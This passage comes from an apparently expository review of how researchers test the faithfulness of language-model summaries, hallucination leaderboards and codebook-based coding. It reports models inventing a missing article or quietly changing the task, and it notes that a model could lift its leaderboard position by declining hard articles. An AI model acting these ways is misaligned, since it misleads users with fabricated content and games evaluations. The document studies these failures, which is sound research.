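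The result also depends on how much of the source the checker sees at once. Some entailment metrics compare each summary sentence with each source sentence separately and keep the best match, because their classifiers were trained on pairs of sentences. Such a metric could wrongly reject the sentence about Doyle, because the year 1874 is in one sentence of the leaflet and Doyle's nineteen years are in the next, and neither alone entails the whole claim. This is a serious weakness for summaries, which often combine information from several places. As *FEQA* explains, a sentence that copies less usually draws on a larger part of the source.

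Question-based metrics, including FEQA, use one program to pick out phrases in the summary and write a question for each, and another to answer the questions from the source. They then compare these answers with those from the summary.

| Question | Answer in the summary | Answer in the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Who kept the lighthouse? | Ann Doyle | Ann Doyle |
| For how many years? | nineteen | nineteen |
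| From what year? | 1874 | 1874 |
| In what year did the lamp go dark? | 1891 | 1891 |
| What broke the lantern glass? | a gale | geese |

Four of the five answers match, and the mismatch shows what is wrong. But the method depends heavily on the choice of questions. If the program had written "What did the gale break?", the answer from the leaflet could easily have been "the glass". The two answers would then match, and the metric would miss the error because the question already assumes that the gale broke something.

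Maynez and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a question-based metric. One summary, which annotators had marked as hallucinated, said that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The program's question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the expected answer, coal, was in the article. Overall, the metric's correlation with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness was only 0.04. They suspected that several problems had compounded one another. They had trained the question-writing program on text written by people, not by other programs, and it could build a summary's errors into its questions. The method also relied on the assumption that a summary is faithful if its answers match the article's, which they thought a poor assumption for such short summaries.

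The small number of questions probably also contributed to the failure. The system produced only 731 questions for the copying program's 500 summaries, about one and a half per summary. One or two questions chosen at random from the table above would usually miss the gale. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against that system than against checking summaries with questions in general.

The third method breaks the summary into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a checker can assess separately.

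| Atomic claim | Supported by the leaflet? |
|---|---|
| Ann Doyle kept the lighthouse at Carrow Point. | yes |
| Doyle kept it for nineteen years. | yes |
| Doyle's time as keeper began in 1874. | yes |
| The lamp went dark once in Doyle's time. | yes |
| The lamp went dark in 1891. | yes |
| The lantern glass broke. | yes |
| A gale broke the lantern glass. | no |

The leaflet supports six of the seven claims. Someone else might reasonably leave out "The lantern glass broke", since the last claim already implies it, and the result would then be five out of six. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, as answers do in the "according to" test.

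Checking every claim with a large language model is expensive. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained much smaller models to do this, using examples that GPT-4 wrote. The examples included realistic but subtle errors and claims whose evidence was spread over several sentences. Their best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

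MiniCheck can give a whole sentence a single verdict because it was trained to check each fact in the sentence. So it should reject the lighthouse sentence that mentions the gale, even though most of that sentence is right. The summary would then score one out of two, the same as with entailment by sentence.

### How to combine the results

Two common ways to turn these results into a score for the summary are to average them and to apply an all-or-nothing rule, which fails the summary if any part of it fails. Assuming the checker makes no mistakes, the lighthouse summary gets the following scores.

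| Unit checked | Units that pass | Average | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 0 of 1 | 0% | fail |
| Sentence | 1 of 2 | 50% | fail |
| Question | 4 of 5 | 80% | fail |
| Atomic claim | 6 of 7 | 86% | fail |

The average for the same summary ranges from 0 to 86 per cent depending on how the evaluator divides the text, so it means little unless one knows which division was used. Punctuation alone can change the average. If the model had ended the summary with "The lamp went dark once in that time. This was in 1891. A gale broke the lantern glass", three of its four sentences would pass, and the average by sentence would rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

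The all-or-nothing rule avoids this problem, but it treats a summary with one wrong word the same as one that is entirely invented. It is also harder on longer summaries. If each claim had a 99 per cent chance of being faithful, a summary with seven claims would be fully faithful 93 per cent of the time, but one with 30 claims only 74 per cent.

Mistakes by the checker add up in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the units that the source supports, a completely faithful summary would pass about 90 per cent of the time when checked as two sentences, but only 70 per cent when checked as seven claims. Smaller units make errors easier to locate, but they also give the checker more chances to wrongly reject a faithful summary.

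The all-or-nothing rule is more useful to someone who plans to rely on a summary without reading the source, because they need to know whether anything in it is wrong. A developer comparing two versions of a model would probably learn more from the average over claims, which can show an improvement even when most summaries still contain an error. Human raters differ in which of the two rules they use.

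### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, publishes a well-known ranking of models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. It also sells the detector that produces the ranking, along with a tool for correcting hallucinations, and it promotes both in the post presenting the results. The company benefits if customers believe that hallucination is common and that its detector works well. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the ranking, because the articles the models summarize are not public and Vectara uses the commercial version of its detector.

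Each model receives an article and instructions to write a concise, factual summary using only the information in the article, without inferring anything. The summary must keep the article's tone and be no longer than a fifth of its length. If the model can't summarise the text, it must reply with a fixed sentence saying so.

The detector, HHEM, is a classifier, not a judge model with written instructions. It compares the summary with the article and gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more consistent summaries. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, so each summary passes or fails as a whole. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that fail.

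Refusals don't count towards the rate, so a model could improve its position by declining to summarise difficult articles. To expose this, Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, and its list of the top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95 per cent.

The hallucination rate covers only part of Vectara's instructions. A summary twice the permitted length can still pass the hallucination check. The instructions also ban inference, which is stricter than requiring the source to entail the summary. The leaflet entails that Doyle's nineteen years ended in 1893, but a model that inferred this would violate the instructions.

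A single score can also hide unsupported claims. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which introduced an updated detector, gives the example of a passage about the film *Boyhood* that describes the story and the cast but doesn't name the director or writer. One sentence of the summary describes the story, and the other names Richard Linklater as director and Linklater and Vanessa Taylor as writers. An early version of the detector gave this summary a nearly perfect 0.98, but version 2.1 gave it 0.26.

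The newer verdict is right, since the passage doesn't support the names. But the score doesn't show which sentence contains the two errors, or that they differ. The claim that Linklater directed *Boyhood* is unsupported but true, while the claim that Taylor wrote it is both unsupported and false.

### Longer and harder articles

By 2025, the leading models had very similar scores near the top of the ranking, so Vectara introduced a new set of articles that November. The set has 7,731 articles, up from 1,000, and the longest are 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. They cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classifies about half of them as highly complex, including an extract from a technical manual that explains how the signals on a chip's pins determine how it starts up.

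Some of the old articles hardly needed summarising. One contained only the title of the television show *Weekly Idol* and a sentence naming its two hosts.

Hallucination rates were much higher on the new articles. Some models had scored below 2 per cent on the old set, but the lowest rate on the new one was 3.3 per cent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Vectara expected the increase, and found that rates were generally higher for complex articles and longer ones. Because the test had become harder, the increase is not evidence that models had become less faithful.

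Part of the effect of length may come from the scoring rule. The instructions limit a summary to a fifth of the article's length, so a longer article allows a longer summary, and more claims have to be right for that summary to pass. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps readers judge how much this matters. The wording of the instructions also changed slightly, which is another reason not to compare old and new rates directly.

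### Why did reasoning models do worse?

Several reasoning models did badly on the new articles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had a hallucination rate of 13.6 per cent and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10 per cent. These were the models of late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced most of them.

The pattern had already appeared in tests on the old articles. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compares four reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length.

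| Developer | Without extended reasoning | Rate | With extended reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3.9% | R1 | 14.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B | 16.1% |

The reasoning model has the higher rate in every pair. In a test of about 1,000 articles, chance could explain the small gaps for OpenAI and Google, but the gaps for DeepSeek and Alibaba are much too large to be chance.

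Vectara tested whether the reasoning itself was the cause by giving V3 the reasoning that R1 had written about each article and telling V3 to use it in its summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9 to 3.3 per cent. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5 per cent.

Vectara concluded that reasoning was probably not the main cause. The experiment suggests that reading R1's reasoning does no harm, and that some reasoning can help. But the training that turned V3 into R1 could still be the cause, since V3 never underwent it. Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, blamed that training in Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*. He argued that developers who train a model to reason have to make sure it keeps its other abilities.

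Vectara also looked at the details R1 added. The passage about *Weekly Idol* doesn't give the show's nationality, but R1 called it South Korean. R1 also described the film *Rio* as animated and identified the plants in "an elaborate grow house" as cannabis. Vectara considered these additions correct, but R1's instructions were not to use its own knowledge.

To see how common this was, Vectara took 50 articles for which its detector had accepted one model's summary and rejected the other's. Five people reviewed the summaries and found hallucinations in 46 of R1's and 19 of V3's. They classified 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's as benign, meaning unsupported but acceptable to a reader. That leaves 13 summaries with more serious hallucinations for R1 and 12 for V3.

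On this sample, R1 looks far less faithful than V3 if every addition counts, but almost equal if benign ones don't. The same may not be true of the full leaderboard, because Vectara picked articles on which its detector had rated the two models differently, and it acknowledges that this may have inflated the share of benign additions. Still, R1's high hallucination rate is not the rate at which it wrote false summaries. A rate that counts both "animated" and an invented screenwriter measures how closely a model kept to its source, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the model's errors would do.

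In *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3*, Vectara scored the summaries with its detector and also with three judge models, following a procedure Google had developed for its FACTS benchmark. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, later described a separate Vectara ranking that relies on a judge model guided by human-annotated examples.

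### Missing content and changed emphasis

A model can get a perfect score on all of these tests by writing very little. The summary "The lighthouse at Carrow Point began operating in 1874" is fully supported by the leaflet but leaves out the keeper, the geese and the broken glass. Maynez and colleagues similarly warned that a program could get full marks for entailment by copying the first sentence of a document, since that sentence always follows from the document. They recommended combining entailment with a comparison to a reference summary, which penalises missing content. However, if the reference contains unsupported material, the comparison brings back the problem with ROUGE.

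An evaluator can also reverse the procedure to test for missing content, writing questions from the source or a good reference summary and trying to answer them from the summary being tested. The one-sentence summary above, for example, would not answer "What put the lamp out?" Someone still has to decide which questions matter, because a summary that answered every possible question about its source would be as long as the source.

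Emphasis is harder to score. The leaflet supports everything in the sentence "The lamp at Carrow Point went dark in Ann Doyle's time as keeper, when the lantern glass broke." But a reader could conclude that Doyle was careless, while the leaflet describes only one failure in her nineteen years, caused by geese. A checker that looks at each claim separately would find no error. The reversed questions might also miss the problem, unless one of them was about how often the lamp failed.

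### Overgeneralisation

A summary can also make a finding seem broader than it was. Suppose a medical paper reports that a drug reduced pain in 40 adults with arthritis, and a summary concludes that "the drug reduces pain". The finding doesn't entail this, because the drug might not work in other people. The change is easy to miss because the drug, the effect and its direction are all correct, and because people often accept general statements that have exceptions, such as "ducks lay eggs", which is true only of females. A classifier trained on human judgements would probably accept many such statements too.

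In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. An overly broad summary might omit the limits on who took part, restate a past-tense result as a present-tense fact, or turn a finding into advice.

Most of the models overgeneralised, even when Peters and Chin-Yee asked them for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of their summaries. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the newest tested, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025.

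Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people, and found an odds ratio for overgeneralising of 4.85, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. They describe the models as nearly five times more likely to overgeneralise, but this is true of the odds, not the probability. If 10 per cent of the human summaries had overgeneralised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35 per cent of the models' summaries did, which is 3.5 times the human rate. The lower end of the interval would mean about 25 per cent.

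## How is faithfulness tested in content analysis?

Research on language models uses "content analysis" for two tasks. In FAITHQA, the benchmark for answers that depart from the request, a model relates or summarises several articles. In the social sciences, a coder sorts texts into categories using a codebook, which defines the categories and gives rules for borderline cases. In both tasks, a model can describe its texts accurately and still be unfaithful if its answer relies on an article the user never supplied or a definition the user did not choose.

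### Three articles, one of them missing

Hao and colleagues collected 200 articles from news websites, 50 each on culture, health, history and technology. They wrote the requests by hand and paired each one with three articles on the same topic. Some requests ask how the articles are related, for example how the first contradicts the second but supports the third. Others ask for a summary and comparison. The researchers then removed one of the three articles at random. A faithful answer points out that an article is missing and asks for it or declines to do the analysis.

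A related task, Response Evaluation, asks how well a person's response answers a question according to an article. Again, one of these three inputs is missing. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers, with the average Constraint Score (out of 10) in brackets.

| Model | Relating articles | Summarising articles | Response Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 (6.83) | 6 (7.60) | 9 (5.73) |
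| GPT-4o-mini | 14 (6.10) | 7 (7.71) | 11 (5.44) |
| LLaMA3-70B | 7 (5.46) | 4 (7.35) | 7 (4.78) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11 (6.05) | 7 (7.24) | 11 (5.58) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 (7.15) | 9 (7.87) | 29 (5.92) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 (6.63) | 5 (7.41) | 22 (5.61) |
| Mistral-7B | 22 (5.41) | 11 (6.08) | 23 (4.46) |

The average scores are probably much higher than the rates of fully correct answers because the Constraint Score gives credit for each condition met. Suppose the judge model lists four conditions of equal weight, one for each article and one for the comparison. An answer that handles two articles well, invents the third and compares all three could score 7.5. Mistral-7B had the highest share of fully correct answers on both article tasks but the lowest average score, so the average is a poor measure of whether a model detects a missing article.

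Models that carried on regardless did so in two ways, one of which was to invent the missing article. When asked how the first article contradicted the second and was supported by the third, GPT-4o summarised the two it had, made up a summary of the third, and used it as support. Sometimes a model labelled its invented article as hypothetical, which at least warns the user.

The other way was to change the task. Given a response and an article but no question, GPT-4o judged the response as a summary of the article and approved of it. Every sentence of such an evaluation could be true of the article, so checking the evaluation against the article would reveal no errors.

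When an article was missing, models that failed usually did so by inventing material. In a breakdown covering three topics, invention accounted for 50 to 95 per cent of the cases, depending on the model and topic. The paper's appendix puts this breakdown under Response Evaluation, but that heading is almost certainly wrong, because the errors counted concern a "third article". Hao and colleagues treated answers that used only the two supplied articles as following the request, even if they did not clearly mention the gap, so some answers in the "fully correct" column may not have pointed out that anything was missing.

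In Response Evaluation, six of the seven models did best when the response was the missing part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 48 per cent of these requests correctly, compared with 10 per cent when the article was missing. This makes sense, since a model can still comment on a response without seeing the article, but has nothing to evaluate if the response is missing. The exact figures are doubtful, though, because the detailed results don't match the main results. GPT-4o averages about 25 per cent in the detailed results but 9 per cent in the main results, and Mistral-7B averages about 2 per cent in the detailed results but 23 per cent in the main results.

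Hao and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of telling whether something is present in a long input. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that labels its third article hypothetical has evidently detected that the article is missing. The design also doesn't distinguish models that miss the gap from models that detect it and comply anyway. A model that always reported missing material would get full marks, as it would on FaithEval's unanswerable questions. The way the researchers built the requests also doesn't guarantee that the first article contradicts the second, so some requests might have had a false premise even with all three articles present.

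### The word "protest" and its definitions

A social scientist who gives a model a codebook usually supplies everything the task needs, but the model may instead sort the texts by what the category names ordinarily mean. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) distinguish the background concept, the broad, loose meaning of a word such as "protest", from the precise concept that a researcher defines for a project. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them from its protest category. A model that relied on the background concept would code such a rally the same way under both codebooks and be wrong under one.

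This resembles the conflict between a supplied passage and a model's parametric knowledge, except that a definition cannot be false in the same way, because a researcher may define "protest" however suits the project.

Halterman and Keith tested models on three real codebooks, each with texts that people had already coded.

| Texts | Categories | Median length of a text | Length of the codebook |
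|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news about political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 28 words | 1,614 words |
| News reports of protests in the United States | 8 | 437 words | 608 words |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 142 | 16 words | 3,910 words |

The researchers rewrote the codebooks in a common format. Each category has a label and a definition, usually followed by notes on what it includes and excludes, and sometimes by examples. The Pakistani codebook defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that becomes violent, but it generally excludes clashes with the police. If an angry mob beats police officers who have raided a gambling den, many people would call it a riot, but under the codebook it is a "violent political demonstration".

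The experiments used four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama-8B and OLMo-7B. All are free to download and small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, which makes the experiments easier to reproduce.

### Seven behavioural tests

Halterman and Keith tested whether a model relied on the definition or the familiar word. They changed the codebook or the text in ways that should have a predictable effect on a model that follows the codebook.

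| Test | Procedure | Faithful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Ask for a label as usual | Use only labels from the codebook |
| Definition recovery | Submit a definition copied from the codebook | Return its label |
| Example recovery | Submit an example copied from the codebook | Return the label given there |
| Order | Reverse or shuffle the categories | Give the same labels as before |
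| Exclusion | Add an arbitrary exception to the codebook, a trigger word to the text, or both | Reject the category only if both are present |
| Generic labels | Replace the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Return the label attached to the right definition |
| Swapped labels | Attach each name to a different category's definition | Return the label attached to the right definition |

The researchers ran all seven tests on the Pakistani data. The tests of legal labels and of recovering definitions and examples require little more than matching text, and three of the models did well on them. OLMo-7B did so badly overall that the researchers dropped it. All four models changed some of their answers when the order of the categories changed, although the order doesn't affect what the categories mean.

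The researchers ran the last three tests only on Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. For the exclusion test, they wrote an exception into the codebook, ruling out the category for any text about an elephant, and inserted the sentence "And we also support elephants" in the text. They chose an absurd rule so that a model could give the right answer only by applying it, since nothing it learned in training connects elephants with riots.

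The test has four combinations, because the codebook may or may not include a note making an exception for texts that mention elephants, and the text may or may not mention them. The category should change only when the note and the elephants are both present, so a model that ignores the note will still be right in three of the four. A model that reacts to any mention of elephants will be wrong when the note is absent. Halterman and Keith therefore required a correct answer in all four. Both models did poorly, and vague wording can't be the reason, because the exception was short, explicit and marked as important.

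The tests with generic and swapped labels measure how much the label names influence the model's answers. Suppose a news summary describes a gunfight between two student organisations, which fits the definition of a riot.

| Codebook | Label attached to the riot definition | Answer from the definition | Answer from the familiar word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | RIOT | RIOT | RIOT |
| Generic | LABEL_1 | LABEL_1 | none available |
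| Swapped | TERRORISM | TERRORISM | RIOT |

Both models did worse with generic labels and with swapped ones, so their performance had depended partly on the original names. Swapped labels are a rather harsh test of fidelity, because a person told to call riots "terrorism" would probably make mistakes too, though the researchers did not test people. Generic labels are fairer because they don't mislead, but they remove information that the researcher may have meant the coder to use, and they make the coder keep track of which number goes with which definition.

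### Scores, definitions and fine-tuning

Halterman and Keith also measured how well the models' labels matched those of human coders, without giving the models any labelled texts beyond the codebook's own examples. They used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) with recall *R* (the share of texts deserving the label that get it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

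Mistral-7B, for instance, was right 83 per cent of the time when it used the label RIOT, but it found only 33 per cent of the riots, so its F1 for that category was 0.47. The researchers averaged the scores across categories, weighting each category by its number of texts. The table compares the results with a program that always chooses the most common category.

| Texts | Most common category | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B after fine-tuning |
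|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| US protests | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The score of 0.65 for US protests, apparently the best untrained result, is only 0.14 higher than labelling every report "protest" would score. Rewriting the codebook helped considerably here, since Llama-8B scored only 0.48 with the original wording, below that baseline of 0.51. On the manifestos, the new format made almost no difference.

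The manifesto task is hard partly because it has so many categories. Halterman and Keith read 62 of Mistral-7B's manifesto answers and found that 45 per cent broke the rules about labels, for example by giving several or making one up. For a sentence in favour of more education funding, the model answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", although the entry for welfare excludes education. In the protest data, the model labelled one event a rally, a word that appeared in the opening sentence, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration.

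F1 measures agreement with the human coders, not with the codebook. Halterman and Keith thought the human label was wrong in 4 to 10 per cent of the answers they read, depending on the dataset. Following the codebook in those cases would lower a model's F1.

They then removed parts of the Pakistani codebook to see which ones Mistral-7B needed. The full codebook gave the best result, and removing parts generally lowered the score. But the model scored higher with only the category labels than with labels and definitions. That is strange if the model was using the definitions, though the result comes from one small model and one codebook.

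Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, raised the scores. Each example consisted of the codebook, a text and the correct label. Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistani data rose by 55 per cent, and Llama-8B reached 0.81. Each model gained only 0.07 on US protests, possibly because those reports are much longer.

However, a higher F1 score after fine-tuning doesn't show that a model follows a codebook better. The codebook is identical in every training example, so the model could learn which texts go with which labels without using the definitions.

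### Repetitions in 2026

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on the same three datasets. The researchers attached every definition to a different label and recorded whether a model's answer followed the definition, kept the label that the human coders used, or did neither. They used 1,000 texts from each dataset and repeated the test with ten rearrangements. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning, in per cent.

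| Texts | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Other or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9 | 20.9 | 66.2 |
| Party manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 66.5 |

Fine-tuning made both models tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, more likely to keep the original label on all three datasets, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It reliably increased their use of the definitions in only one of the six cases, by 2 points, and on the US protests it made both models follow the definitions less. So fine-tuning mainly taught them to reproduce past coding. That is fine for a project whose categories never change, but a researcher who revised a definition might keep getting labels based on the old one.

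Using a larger model did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 200 texts from each dataset, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the protest and violence texts and none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label about half the time.

Labelled examples influenced the models more than definitions did. When Mishra and colleagues rearranged the definitions but included similar texts with their old labels as examples, Mistral-7B's F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02. When they relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Under the original scheme, examples also improved accuracy on the Pakistani and manifesto data, but choosing the most common label among the examples, without a language model, achieved 74 to 93 per cent of that improvement.

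*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests of order, generic labels and swapped labels on a task where everyday meanings are especially misleading. Given a news report and two named parties, a model has to classify what one did to the other. The correct category for an activist's hunger strike against the security forces is a threat when the activist announces it, a protest when they carry it out, and a concession (labelled YIELD) when they end it after negotiations.

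Definitions helped here. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average F1 was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. So the earlier finding that definitions made results worse does not always hold.

With generic labels, the models still scored 0.57 using short definitions and 0.52 using the fuller codebook, but only 0.15 using labelled examples without full definitions. So these models could use definitions when the label names were uninformative. But with swapped labels, no method scored above 0.19. This suggests that small models take in the definition but follow the label's familiar meaning when the two conflict.

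The swapped-label scores probably exaggerate the failure, though. He and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions and some definitions still contained the original names, so the models received contradictory directions. The same flaw may affect the Pakistani results of Mishra and colleagues, who moved each entry to its new label without changing the text. In the version of the codebook that Halterman and Keith printed, the entry for assassination explains one example with "This is an ASSASSINATION", which would point to the wrong answer under another label.

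The order test doesn't have this problem. He and colleagues found that reversing the order of categories in the fuller codebook changed 21.2 per cent of the labels, but accuracy stayed almost the same (0.619 before and 0.625 after). Two researchers could therefore obtain about equally accurate datasets that disagreed on a fifth of the events, only because they listed the categories in a different order.

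An alternative is to rely less on the model's reading of the whole codebook. He et al. compared their results with an older system, for which researchers had rewritten the codebook's rules as statements. The system tested which statements the text entailed and combined the results through a decision tree. It scored 0.824, well above every language model that read the codebook directly. This approach takes more work for each new codebook, but the program enforces the order in which the rules apply.

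None of these experiments included a leading model. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the results can't show how often the strongest models of 2026 rely on the usual meaning of a familiar word instead of the definition they are given.

### Whose error is an incomplete codebook?

In a later paper, *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) distinguish two sources of wrong labels. The coder may misapply the definition, or the researcher may have left the definition incomplete. They argue that language models make the second kind of error more likely. Human coders ask whether strikes count or how many people must be present, which forces the researcher to decide, whereas a model given only the word "protest" will label every text without asking.

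They compared four established codebooks to show how much there is to decide. The codebooks came from CAMEO, the Crowd Counting Consortium, ACE (a programme for extracting information from text) and ACLED (a hand-coded dataset on violence and protest).

| Event | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest by one person | excluded | excluded | included by implication | included |
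| Violence by protesters | included | excluded | separate subclass | included |
| Online protest | probably excluded | excluded | not mentioned | included |
| Labour strike | included | excluded | separate subclass | not coded |
| Hunger strike | not mentioned | excluded | separate subclass | not mentioned |

A report that "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" could therefore count as a protest in one dataset and not in another, without either dataset being wrong. If the researcher's codebook doesn't specify which definition to use, a model that defaults to the ordinary meaning of "protest" isn't violating it.

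Researchers often correct for errors in a model's labels by having experts code a sample by hand, but this does not fix an incomplete definition. In the simplest version, they take the share of all texts that the model labels as reporting protests, and subtract the difference between the model's rate and the experts' rate on the sample. Suppose the model finds protests in 30 per cent of articles, and its rate on the sample is 4 percentage points higher than the experts'. The corrected estimate is 26 per cent. But if the study was meant to cover only peaceful protests, the codebook did not mention violence, and violent protests account for 6 of those 26 points, the right answer is 20 per cent. The correction misses this error because the experts used the same codebook and also counted violent protests.

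Halterman and Keith simulated data in which peaceful protests slightly increased an outcome and violent ones strongly reduced it. They generated 10,000 model labels and 1,000 expert labels, estimated the effect of protests with a standard correction method, and repeated the process 250 times. With a complete codebook, the estimates centred on the true effect, and more accurate models gave narrower ranges. With a codebook that didn't mention violence, the estimates were biased however accurate the model was. The researchers built the importance of violence into the data, so the simulation shows that an incomplete codebook can bias estimates, but not that it often does so in practice.

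No codebook covers every possible case, so Halterman and Keith suggest two standards for a sufficiently complete one. It should address every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. But two political scientists may agree because they share an unwritten assumption, such as that violent events don't count, rather than because of anything in the codebook.

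Some recent work uses very short definitions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has a language model draft codebooks for published political-science papers, limiting each definition to ten words. By comparison, CAMEO's definition of protest is more than 700 words long.

### Auditing coded interviews

One practical response is to record how a model reached each label. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension that sends a model one text or segment at a time and saves the instructions, the text and the answer in a spreadsheet. They tried it with GPT 5.2 on 23 interviews from an earlier study of how researchers share data. That study's codebook listed categories without full definitions, so they took definitions from the dissertation behind the study and left out categories that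 it did not describe clearly enough.

For each of three topics, such as ethics review boards, the model had to report whether an interview mentioned the topic, count the mentions and quote them. Two separate runs gave the same answers about whether each topic appeared in each interview. But the model found more mentions than the human coders had. It counted 43 or 44 mentions of review boards, compared with 33 in the original study, even though that study covered 30 interviews.

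Lu and colleagues report that the model and the humans found each topic in a similar number of interviews, for example 15 each for consent procedures. But these totals come from different sets of interviews, so they don't show that the model and the humans chose the same ones. The perfect agreement between runs doesn't show this either, because a model can misread a definition the same way twice. The saved quotations are more useful because a researcher can read the extra mentions and decide whether the model overcounted or the human coders missed something.

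### Codebooks written by models

Researchers also use language models to write codebooks. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) gave eight models the same samples from 668 workplace interviews and asked each to write a codebook for six themes. The models included Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5, which are much stronger than the models in the label-swapping experiments.

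GPT-4.1's codebooks had 15 categories on average, while DeepSeek v4-pro's had 25. On workload, Opus 4.8 had separate categories for working hours, the causes of heavy workloads, time for recovery, stress, and whether the workload was sustainable. GPT-4.1 used three broader categories, none specifically for working hours. Both models could code the interviews consistently, but a researcher using GPT-4.1's codebook would have no separate count of complaints about long hours.

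Tamme and colleagues then had every model code all 13,166 passages three times with its own codebook and three times with one written by Opus 4.8. With its own codebook, each model's coding was fairly consistent across runs, with an average Krippendorff's alpha from 0.76 to 0.92. Agreement between different models using the Opus codebook was only about 0.69. Writing the codebook gave a model no consistent advantage in applying it.

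Different models agreed with each other less than repeated runs of the same model did, which suggests that each model filled in or altered the written definitions in its own way. If the definitions had settled every case and the models had followed them, the two levels of agreement should have been about the same. The gap doesn't show whether the models disregarded clear rules or the Opus codebook left too much open. Finding out would require experts to code the disputed passages from the codebook alone, and Tamme and colleagues included no human coding.

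## Why do people accept fluent answers that are unfaithful?

Most of the scores described so far depend at some point on a person noticing that an answer is wrong. Raters mark summaries, experts code interviews, and researchers check judge models against people. Chatbot users usually have only their own judgement to rely on. If good prose makes errors harder to notice, unfaithful answers will mislead users, and some will also be labelled faithful in benchmarks.

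### Statements that are easy to read

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy it feels to take in information. This is a property of the reader's experience, whereas the fluency of a translation or summary is a property of the text. Good prose usually produces processing fluency, but so do clear print and repetition.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were a little harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier ones true significantly more often, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. The effect was small, at about an eighth of a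 standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of about 0.13).

The effect of easy reading on judged truth may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies and found that colour contrast made no difference to judged truth, even when an easy-to-read statement unexpectedly followed several hard ones. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier. When they combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

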